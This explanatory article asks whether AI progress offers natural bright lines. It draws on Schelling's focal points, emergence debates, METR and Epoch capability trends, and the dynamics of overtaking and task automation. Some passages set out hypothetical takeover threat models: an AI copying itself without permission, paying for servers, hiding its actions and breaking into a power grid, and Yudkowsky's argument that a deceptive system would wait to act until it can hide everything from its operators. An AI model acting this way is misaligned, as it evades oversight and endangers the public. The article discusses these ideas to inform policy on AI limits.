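# Whether AI progress offers natural places for bright lines

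## What is a bright line, and what would make one natural?

AI developers improve their systems in small steps. A company releases a model, and a few months later it releases another that does somewhat better on most tasks, after changing the training data, adding tools or letting the model work longer on each problem. Governments, companies and campaigners who want a firm limit on this process have to say where it should fall. This is difficult because each new system looks much like the one before it, which people have already accepted, so no single release stands out as the one to refuse. The debate over bright lines in AI is about whether some points in this progress are real breaks that give a reason to set a limit there, or whether every limit is arbitrary.

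A bright line is a limit stated so clearly that everyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. The term comes from law, where a bright-line rule decides the result by objective facts such as a date or a distance, while a balancing test leaves a judge to weigh several factors. Writers on AI policy more often use "red line", which means a prohibition on something the people who set it regard as intolerable. A red line can be very vague. For example, Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes Robert Malley, then the US special envoy for Iran, warning that the United States would not stand by if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort", a phrase that doesn't specify a measurable limit such as a number of centrifuges.

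Vague red lines can be made brighter. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a procedure of writing down what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then going through cases until the grey area between them is too small to matter.

### How small steps wear down a limit

In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a child told by a parent to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which does not yet count as being in. He stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim too far away.

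Strategists call this salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without setting off major wars, traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to slice away more and more of their own party. According to Schelling, the method works because every commitment has some threshold below which nobody will act on it, and that threshold is usually unclear. If a trivial breach differs from a serious one only in degree, an intruder can start below the threshold and gradually go further without any single step seeming to call for a response. In AI, the steps need not be anyone's tactic. Most are ordinary product work, but they still put whoever holds the line in the parent's position.

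There is some evidence that vague limits are more likely to be crossed than clear ones. The political scientist Daniel Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected the cases since 1918 in which a state seized territory and presented its rival with the result. Two-thirds of these seizures targeted either an island between two countries' core territories or an ambiguous stretch of border. That share is more striking because clear borders presumably far outnumber such places. The remaining third involved no such ambiguity, so clarity alone did not protect the territory.

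Vagueness can also be useful. Schelling thought that a country with a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to would make its loopholes less inviting. Drawing a bright line gives up this advantage, because the other side then knows exactly how far it can go without a reaction.

### Focal points, and why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

A legislator can set a clear line at any number, but getting rivals to agree on that number and keep to it is harder. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that rivals tend to converge on a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them and that each expects the others to pick for that reason. Later writers also call this a Schelling point.

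Schelling tried the idea on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When people had to name heads or tails and would win a prize for matching a partner they could not talk to, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. In another puzzle, fifteen people had to pick a meeting place from a map that showed several crossroads but only one house. Eleven chose the house, and the other four each chose a different crossroads and met no one. An option stands out partly by being the only one of its kind, but other details in the problem can change which option people choose. Players who had to split a $25 tax, knowing only that their incomes were $100 and $150, leaned towards paying $10 and $15. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits, most went back to equal halves. A debate with many candidate lines, each supported by its own argument, may likewise end with none that stands out.

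The same reasoning applies to retreats. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold there, but if she falls back to 49, the other side will expect her to keep conceding. Troops who withdraw to a river can make a stand there because both armies see it as a place to stop, and neither sees a position two miles behind the river that way. The only argument for stopping at a focal point may be "If not here, where?", but even that argument doesn't work for a point that looks just like the points around it.

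Schelling concluded that limits hold best at differences of kind, and that "none" is more conspicuous than "some". His leading example was poison gas, which the main European armies of the Second World War did not use against each other in battle. A rule permitting some gas would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which "no gas" avoided. He made the same argument about nuclear weapons in passages of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints. If ten bombs are permissible, eleven are hard to rule out, and one legitimate target soon leads to a second. Schelling found no natural break among the possible sizes and uses of nuclear weapons, which he thought was why limits short of zero would be so hard to hold. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large load of ordinary explosive,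 so the limit at zero rests on everyone expecting everyone else to treat the first nuclear explosion as a different matter, rather than on physics.

Thomas Schelling observed in his Nobel lecture, posted on LessWrong as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than written ones. He recalled that President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. The convention against using nuclear weapons survived that remark.

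It is unclear how far all this applies to AI. A commenter on Isegoria's extracts argues that armies avoided gas largely because gas shells were of little use and commanders preferred high explosive. If that is right, the gas limit held when few people wanted to cross it, whereas AI developers have strong commercial reasons to cross most of the limits others propose for them. Schelling's adversaries could also hardly talk to each other, while governments can negotiate AI rules at length, with definitions and annexes. Schelling granted that negotiators with enough time and legal help could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere. But he thought focal points also influence open negotiations, though less strongly, and noted that long haggling over complicated formulas often ends in equal shares or a round number.

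A larger difficulty is that people already use AI widely, so the line can no longer be "none" for AI as a whole. It has to be "none" of something specific, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission, and the dispute then becomes what counts as that thing.

### Four senses of "natural"

A focal point can lie where little changes. People who call a line in AI natural usually mean more than that it stands out, but they do not all mean the same thing. The word has at least four senses, and everyday cases show that a point can be natural in one sense but not in the others.

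A measured property can jump, as when water cooling smoothly in a freezer turns from liquid to solid at 0°C. Freezing does not sustain itself, since it stops if the freezer stops removing heat, and little depends on whether one ice tray has frozen. The jump also does not have to happen at a number that stands out, and on the Fahrenheit scale water freezes at 32. The counterpart in AI is a jump in a measured ability, where a model suddenly does well at a task that slightly weaker models failed.

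A system's dynamics can change before its measurements do. Suppose each infected person infects 0.9 others on average. A hundred new cases then shrink to about 35 after ten rounds of transmission. At an average of 1.1, they grow to about 259. On the day the average passes 1, the hospitals are no fuller than the day before and the virus is no more harmful. Doctors learn that the average has passed 1 only from later case counts. In AI, the corresponding worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

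Consequences can change sharply even when the underlying quantity rises steadily. Suppose the lake behind a concrete dam rises by a centimetre an hour. The village below is unaffected for weeks, until the water reaches the crest and spills over into the houses. The inflow has not changed, and someone reading the gauge without knowing the dam's height would see nothing special about that level. (If the dam is made of earth, the spill also erodes the crest and lets more water through, so the dynamics change along with the consequences.) Similarly, an AI model's knowledge of biology might improve steadily until it is enough to get an untrained person past the last obstacle to a weapon.

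A point can also be conspicuous without marking a difference between its two sides. A river that serves as a border often has the same soil, crops and weather on both banks. Schelling noted that the terrain a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border differed little from that a hundred miles south of it. He also noted that even a parallel of latitude, invisible on the ground, had served as a stopping place in Korea. A round number of arithmetic operations would be a line of this type in AI.

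Jumps, changes in dynamics and sharp changes in consequences are natural breaks, because each gives a reason to draw a line there even if nobody had noticed the spot. A point that is merely conspicuous is only a focal point. Arguments about AI often confuse one of these with another. For example, a smooth curve of test scores does not show that the consequences will be smooth, and a threshold is not dangerous just because everyone knows about it.

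### Inputs, capabilities and behaviour

Where a line can go depends partly on how developers make a model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts each fragment of an enormous body of text from the fragments before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Pretraining loss is the model's prediction error on text it has not seen, and lower is better. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves, through worked examples, ratings of its answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success.

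Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion fragments would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An input-based line limits what goes into a model, such as training compute. A capability-based line limits what a model is able to do, as measured by tests. A behaviour-based line limits what a system actually does. A government worried about AI systems that copy themselves could forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP, hoping that smaller models will lack the ability. It could instead forbid models that pass a test of setting up a working copy on another server, or forbid the copying itself. Developers can estimate FLOP before training starts,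 but they can't tell from the estimate what the model will be able to do, still less what it will do once someone adds tools. A test comes closer to measuring what people fear, but developers can't run it until the model exists. A rule against copying covers the act itself, so a system able to copy itself would comply as long as it never did.

Behaviour here means the system's conduct, not its user's. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others, illustrates this distinction with surveillance. The EU's AI Act restricts how people may use AI video surveillance, whereas a behavioural red line would forbid an AI agent from spying through webcams even when spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request.

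### Four tests for a candidate line

The four questions below are this reference's own yardstick for any proposed line.

- Does something really change there?
- Can people see the crossing in time to act on it?
- Would parties with opposed interests agree on which side of the line a given system lies?
- Does the line fall before the danger?

Published criteria partly overlap with these. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records discussions among 76 experts from 16 countries, who considered political feasibility, difficulty of measurement and clarity of definition. All three affect whether opposed parties could agree. The World Economic Forum article's criteria are clarity, universality and "obvious unacceptability", which means that a violation should be a severe harm in itself. This last criterion makes agreement easier, but if people can cross a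 line only by doing severe harm, the line lies at the danger and not before it. Russell and his co-authors would compensate by having developers give high-confidence guarantees of compliance in advance. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* also calls for such proof, but acknowledges that developers probably could not provide it for many current language models.

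Opposed parties also agree more easily on some subjects than on others. According to the World Economic Forum article, whether a model has given effective advice on a weapon depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. A developer and a regulator could therefore read the same transcript and disagree. Copying without permission is easier to establish because it consists of identifiable actions.

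A line can do well on one test and badly on another. When the average number of people each case infects rises above 1, an epidemic starts to grow, but nobody sees the change happen. Two armies will agree about who has crossed a river, even though nothing important changes there. The crest of a dam is a real break and easy to see, but it makes a poor line because the village is about to flood by the time the water reaches it. Engineers who want a warning put a mark below the crest. Whether the mark sits one metre below or two is a matter of judgment, much as with a speed limit, but they need a mark because water that passes the crest will flood the village.

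## Do AI capabilities jump, or do they rise smoothly?

If an AI ability arrived all at once, a government or company that saw the jump coming could set its limit just below it. Researchers have argued since 2022 over whether abilities arrive this way, partly because they measure progress in different ways, and progress looks much smoother on some measures than on others.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

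As developers use more training compute, pretraining loss falls along a power law: each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage. Strictly, this applies only to the part of the loss above a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. Ignoring that floor, if the cut is 10 per cent, a loss of 3.0 falls to 2.7 with ten times the compute, 2.43 with a hundred times and 2.19 with a thousand times. On a chart with logarithmic scales, these points lie on a straight line, and no place on it stands out from the rest. Developers use such regularities, called scaling laws, to predict the loss of a large model from the losses of a few small ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that the curves for loss extend over more than seven orders of magnitude.

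Loss averages over all kinds of text, though, and people care about what a model can do. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which progress looked quite different. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a typical chart, the score stays at the level of random guessing while compute grows many times over, then climbs steeply.

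On three-digit addition, for example, models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later passed the test with no major change of design.

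These results are less useful for placing a limit than they look. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to do the same arithmetic, roughly five times as much as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data can lower it. The charts also have few data points. PaLM's jump on Word in Context falls between a model with 62 billion parameters and one with 540 billion, which took about ten times the compute. A gradual rise between those two sizes would have produced the same chart.

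### How harsh scoring makes jumps

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics produce smooth, predictable change.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is ten tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or a few digits), and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

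| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When a ten-token answer earns a mark only if every token is correct, raising a model's per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 hardly changes its score. An increase of about the same size, from 0.80 to 0.99, takes the score from poor to excellent. If each correct token earned a tenth of a mark instead, the score would rise steadily throughout. With longer answers, the all-or-nothing score stays near zero until accuracy is higher. At a hundred tokens, a model that gets 95 per cent of tokens right almost never produces a perfect answer. At 99 per cent it succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and it needs 99.9 per cent to succeed 90 per cent of the time.

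When Schaeffer and his co-authors redrew the published results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes exact-match scores that jump while loss and token probability follow a smooth power law.

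Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They looked again at six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers. That measure improved even among small models whose scores were still at the level of guessing. This was an early sign of progress, but it did not allow them to predict when the scores would start to rise. They also thought all-or-nothing scoring could be only part of the explanation for the jumps, because some occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the model does not have to get a long chain of tokens right.

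Calling a jump an artefact of scoring can also mislead. A version that is 90 per cent correct is no use to someone who needs a program to run or a proof to be valid. The exact-match curve is the relevant one for that person, even if researchers can find a smoother curve using a different measure.

### Which jumps survive a change of scoring

Du and colleagues tested the reply directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They took models at many intermediate stages of training and plotted their results on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, against pretraining loss instead of compute. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, the probability the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a four-choice question,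 a model that gives each choice a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, while a model that gives 0.70 to the correct choice and 0.10 to each of the others scores 0.12.

If harsh scoring had caused the jump, the two continuous measures should have improved steadily from the start. All three measures instead began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This is good evidence that some thresholds are more than artefacts, at least for broad exams of this type. But a threshold of this kind is the place where a score starts to climb away from guessing, so it is closer to a bend in the curve than to a step. Researchers also had to train models on both sides of it to find out where it was. (Whether governments could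 set a limit on loss itself is a matter for a later section.)

Other evidence comes from watching a single model as it learns. In a phenomenon called grokking, a small network learning a task such as arithmetic with remainders first memorises its training examples and only much later, sometimes abruptly, begins to answer new ones correctly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* used continuous internal measures, to which the objection about harsh scoring does not apply, and still found discontinuous behaviour. These are small models, however. A large model learns many things at once, so a sudden change in one may not show in its overall results.

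Whether scores jump or rise smoothly also depends on the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the BIG-Bench researchers used two indicators, "linearity" for tasks on which scores rise steadily with scale and "breakthroughness" for tasks on which they rise sharply past some point. The abilities that worry governments probably don't all belong to the same group.

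### How often other technologies jump

The dispute so far concerns individual tests, but a jump large enough to change the world's situation would have to show up on measures that people care about. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how common such jumps are. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts, a research group that studies long-run questions about AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) By this measure, chess programs gained slightly more than five years of progress in a single step in 2007.

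Steps of more than about ten years appeared to be rare. By the page's last update, in May 2020, AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. Its search was unfinished, so the count can't be turned into a percentage. The group knew of no compelling argument for expecting large discontinuities in AI more often than this very low base rate suggests, though it regarded the question as open.

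AI Impacts rejected some arguments for a jump that are still common. One is that human brains differ fairly little from those of other apes, yet humans are vastly more successful, so a small improvement in AI might also have enormous effects. AI Impacts answered that evolution does not seem to have been selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful abilities and would probably reach weaker versions first. Another argument is that a developer who has built one AGI can quickly run a million copies. But this is true of all software, and the new program normally replaces a slightly worse one that was already running on a million machines.

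*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why most technologies improve gradually. They combine many small inventions, and a product missing one or two of them is usually somewhat worse but still works. Guns, for example, began as weapons inferior to crossbows and improved through muskets to rifles. Powered flight came more suddenly, because few people were working on it and there is little between flying and not flying. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, since a chain reaction does not occur until many pieces are in place. Large companies are already spending heavily on AI, so neglect is unlikely to produce a jump as it did with aircraft. AI could still jump if it resembles the bomb. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have long disagreed about roughly this question, and the next section covers their dispute.

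AI Impacts left out first occurrences, which matter a great deal for bright lines. When the first scooter of a new brand leaves the factory, for example, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely more than all earlier progress. The group considered such cases common and uninteresting because, if a first were important, some broader measure would usually have been rising beforehand. That may well be right about progress, but a first occurrence breaks any limit set at "none". The first AI system to copy itself without permission would break such a limit even if test scores for the separate steps of copying had been rising for years. A low base rate for jumps is therefore no reason to think the first case unimportant.

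### Steps and bends in the recent data

A sudden gain is easy to confuse with a faster rate of gain. Imagine an index of AI ability that rises by 10 points a year, with a new model every three months that adds 2.5 points. If one model adds 22.5 points, the index has taken a step that puts it two years ahead of the trend. If instead the rate doubles, each new model adds 5 points and none looks remarkable beside the one before, but after a year the index is 10 points above the old trend. This change of slope is a bend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a sudden change of rate as a discontinuity too, whereas AI Impacts counts only a single advance that lands far above the trend. For someone drawing a line, a step leaves a gap between two models, but a bend becomes visible only after several releases.

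The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It introduced the 50 per cent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however quickly the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

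The exponential has since become steeper. Using an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 196 days over the whole period, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Its older task set gave 165 and 109 days for the two recent periods, so growth sped up on both sets, but by different amounts. The change was hard to see at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August that progress that year was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much. He also found no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

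One release in early 2026 did look like a step. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, had a horizon of about twelve. That increase is about one and a quarter doublings, which would take some 250 days at the long-run pace or 110 days at the pace since 2024. In AI Impacts' terms, the model was between one and six months early, far less than ten years. The twelve-hour estimate is very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even at 66 hours, Opus 4.6 would have been less than two years ahead of the long-run trend.

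A change in the rate of progress is easier to establish than a sudden jump, because the rate is estimated from many models and a jump from only one or two. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

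METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That rate is well within the range of METR's earlier estimates for recent years, so the new figures show no break in the exponential trend.

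*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, looked for changes of slope more formally. It fitted eight possible curves to earlier data on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models. The measures were METR's horizons, an index built from mathematics tests, an index from a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. On three of the four, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older models had.

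This is the best evidence for a recent break in general AI progress, and it includes a sudden jump as well as a faster rate of improvement, but it is not conclusive. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit any single measure almost as well as a break did, and WeirdML showed no acceleration at all. Epoch AI also noted that the three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because computers can check answers automatically. The change also had no single cause that a regulator could have named in advance. Over the same few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning, gave models more computing time per question and had them write out their reasoning.

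There are signs of another bend since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data on Anthropic's models. It estimated that the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 (almost no change) to 2.9. METR cautioned that the models might be overfitted to the tests. The discussion of automated research covers how much of the speed-up AI itself caused.

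All these findings also depend on the scale used to measure ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. If that is right, a bend in the curve may come from the index rather than from a change in the pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's own data. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model could cross the easy range quickly and appear to leap. This problem affects the size of the gaps between models much more than their order.

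### From a smooth index to a single ability

Suppose an index averages a thousand abilities, and each day one of them goes from absent to complete. The index rises in a straight line for nearly three years, even though every ability in it jumped. A smooth index is therefore compatible with any number of sudden changes, as long as they happen at different times. But it does make it unlikely that most of the tested abilities jumped at once in a single release.

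In the model behind Epoch AI's indices, ability can grow steadily while success on some questions jumps. The model gives the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly as σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates weak systems from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When *a* is 1, the chance rises from 12 to 88 per cent as ability goes from two units below the difficulty to two units above. When *a* is 5, the same rise takes less than one unit. If ability grows at a steady rate, success on the first question could therefore rise over several releases, and success on the second between one release and the next.

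Time horizons also leave out a lot of variation. GPT-5's horizon at a 50 per cent success rate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Differences between kinds of work are even larger. Faisal cites the writer Ramez Naam, who analysed internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI and put horizons on the companies' real work at about 9 and 16 minutes, at an 80 per cent success rate. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

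An index can still help people plan, since a steady trend shows roughly when systems will be much stronger overall. It can't predict when a particular ability will arrive, such as guiding someone through the last step of making a weapon. Anyone worried about that ability has to test for it directly, preferably at short intervals and with partial credit, because an all-or-nothing test may show nothing until shortly before the model succeeds. Even direct tests can leave the shape of progress unclear. In METR's November update, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. A year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar", and now Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", though METR judged none of the designs good enough to use. The overall trend had not broken during that year. The grades were too coarse, and the tasks of this type too few,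 to tell whether the ability jumped or rose smoothly.

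## Can smooth progress have sudden consequences?

Even if AI systems improve steadily, their possible effects may change abruptly. This can happen when a system overtakes a rival that isn't improving, or when it gains the last of several abilities that do little harm separately.

### Overtaking a rival

Chess ratings show how the overtaking works. On the Elo scale, a player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half.

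| Rating gap (*d*) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −400 | 9% |
| −200 | 24% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Suppose a program gains 50 rating points a year and plays a person whose rating never changes. If it starts 1,200 points behind, its expected score rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent in the first eight years, which the person would hardly notice. It reaches 9 per cent after 16 years and 50 per cent after 24. After 32 years, the person, who used to win nearly every game, has an expected score of 9 per cent.

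Smooth progress can have sudden consequences, as Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, argued in an essay called *Horses*. Chess engines gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, yet a grandmaster who could expect to beat a computer in 90 per cent of games in 2000 would have lost 90 per cent ten years later. (At exactly 50 points a year the reversal would take about 15 years, so either engines improved faster in that decade or the figures are rough.) Mechanical engines also improved steadily for about two centuries, and people kept using horses for most of that time. Between 1930 and 1950, the number of horses in the United States fell by 90 per cent. Jones saw something similar in his own work. New colleagues used to bring him their questions, but within six months 80 per cent of those questions were going to Claude instead.

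The reversal is even sharper when only the overall winner matters. A program rated 100 points below its opponent scores an average of 36 per cent of the points per game but, leaving draws aside, has less than a 1 per cent chance of winning most of 101 games. If it is rated 100 points above, its chance is over 99 per cent. Similarly, once a tractor is cheaper than a horse over a whole season, a farmer has little reason to keep the horse.

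The same history looks slow when programs are compared with the full range of human players. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882 for the best player on record, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to cross that range. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* argues that if other narrow skills behave like chess, general AI should also take some time to get from the least skilled jobs to AI research. The essay also gives reasons for doubt. For example, the methods people use to think might benefit far more from extra computing power than chess algorithms do.

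So overtaking is abrupt for one particular rival and gradual for a large and varied group. Many of the rivals that matter for safety are particular ones, such as the security team at a bank or the software that monitors an AI agent. But unlike horses, these rivals can improve. If the rival gains 40 points a year while the AI system gains 50, the AI system takes 80 years instead of 16 to go from 9 to 91 per cent.

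### Completing a set

Suppose an AI system could do serious damage on its own only if it could copy itself to another server, pay for that server, hide what it was doing and break into a power grid. Three of these abilities arrive in successive years, and the last one arrives five years later. The number of abilities grows gradually, but the damage is impossible until the last one arrives. Someone who tested each ability separately would know for five years that three of the four were in place, without knowing whether the fourth was one year away or ten. The other three would have kept improving during that time, so the first system with all four might already be very good at them.

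*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a gradual process may have suddenly put humans far ahead of other apes. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but general intelligence may have emerged only once the last of several necessary factors was good enough. Today's AI systems might similarly lack only long-term memory, or some other ability that nobody has thought to check.

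A set also gives defenders an opportunity, because they only have to keep one piece missing. To do that, they need to know what belongs to the set and be sure that nothing can replace the missing piece. For example, a system that can't write an intrusion program may be able to buy one.

Yudkowsky has also argued that a small gain in ability can change what a system has reason to do. An AI system that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would still get caught, so if it wants something they would prevent, it does best to wait until it is certain of hiding everything. If so, there would be no series of half-successful attempts to warn the operators. The argument assumes that the system judges its own abilities well, since an overconfident one would try too early and give itself away.

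### People fill the gaps

The main argument against sudden consequences is that AI systems don't need every ability a job requires before they can contribute, because people already have the others. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this argument to Yudkowsky in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), the transcript of a long online discussion. If an industry depends on 100 tasks and AI can do five, people do the other 95. Later, AI does 15 and people do 85. Output grows as the share of automated tasks grows, and AI never takes over the work all at once. Ngo thought culture was such a sharp threshold for humans because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn it from.

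The argument is strong for ordinary economic work, where firms have every reason to combine people with whatever tools exist. But how smooth the process looks depends on what one measures. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks that each take a person a day, one after another, and that AI does its tasks in no time. Every further task it takes over saves exactly one day. The speed of the whole project behaves differently:

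| Tasks AI can do | Days the project takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 1.05 times |
| 50 | 50 | 2 times |
| 90 | 10 | 10 times |
| 99 | 1 | 100 times |

If a job consists of 100 equally long tasks and automated tasks take almost no time, automating the first 50 doubles its speed, and so does going from 98 to 99. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". In their model, which they calibrated to historical data, automation accelerates economic growth, but remarkably slowly, because output depends on the tasks people still do, even when machines do most of them. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* warns that automating almost everything could have far less effect than automating everything. It adds that even fully automated science might have to wait for physical experiments.

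Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, thinks it is a mistake to expect the leap that the table seems to show when the last person leaves. He argues that an AI system will do the last task badly before it does it well, so by the time people leave, they will only have been improving the result a little. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how horses left transport or how people left competitive Go.

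People can also fill the gaps in an AI system's skills only if they are present, quick enough and willing, and in the cases governments fear most, at least one of these conditions is often not met. An AI system running on a stolen server has no colleagues to cover for its weaknesses, so it needs the full set of skills itself, as our ancestors did.

Removing the need for human help can matter a great deal when that help is slow. Suppose an intrusion into a computer network takes 100 steps, and an AI agent does 99 of them in a second each, but the last takes a person an hour. The whole attack takes about 62 minutes. If the agent learns to do the last step in a second too, the attack takes 100 seconds, which is 37 times faster and probably too fast for the defenders to respond.

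Help may also exist but be unavailable to the person who wants it. A company that lacks a chemist can hire one, but someone planning a mass poisoning can't advertise for one, and most chemists would refuse. Without a willing expert, that person can't carry out the attack until an AI system can do the chemist's work. If an expert does agree to help, the attack becomes possible before AI has all the abilities it requires, so the danger comes earlier and doesn't jump when AI gains the last of them.

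### The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky

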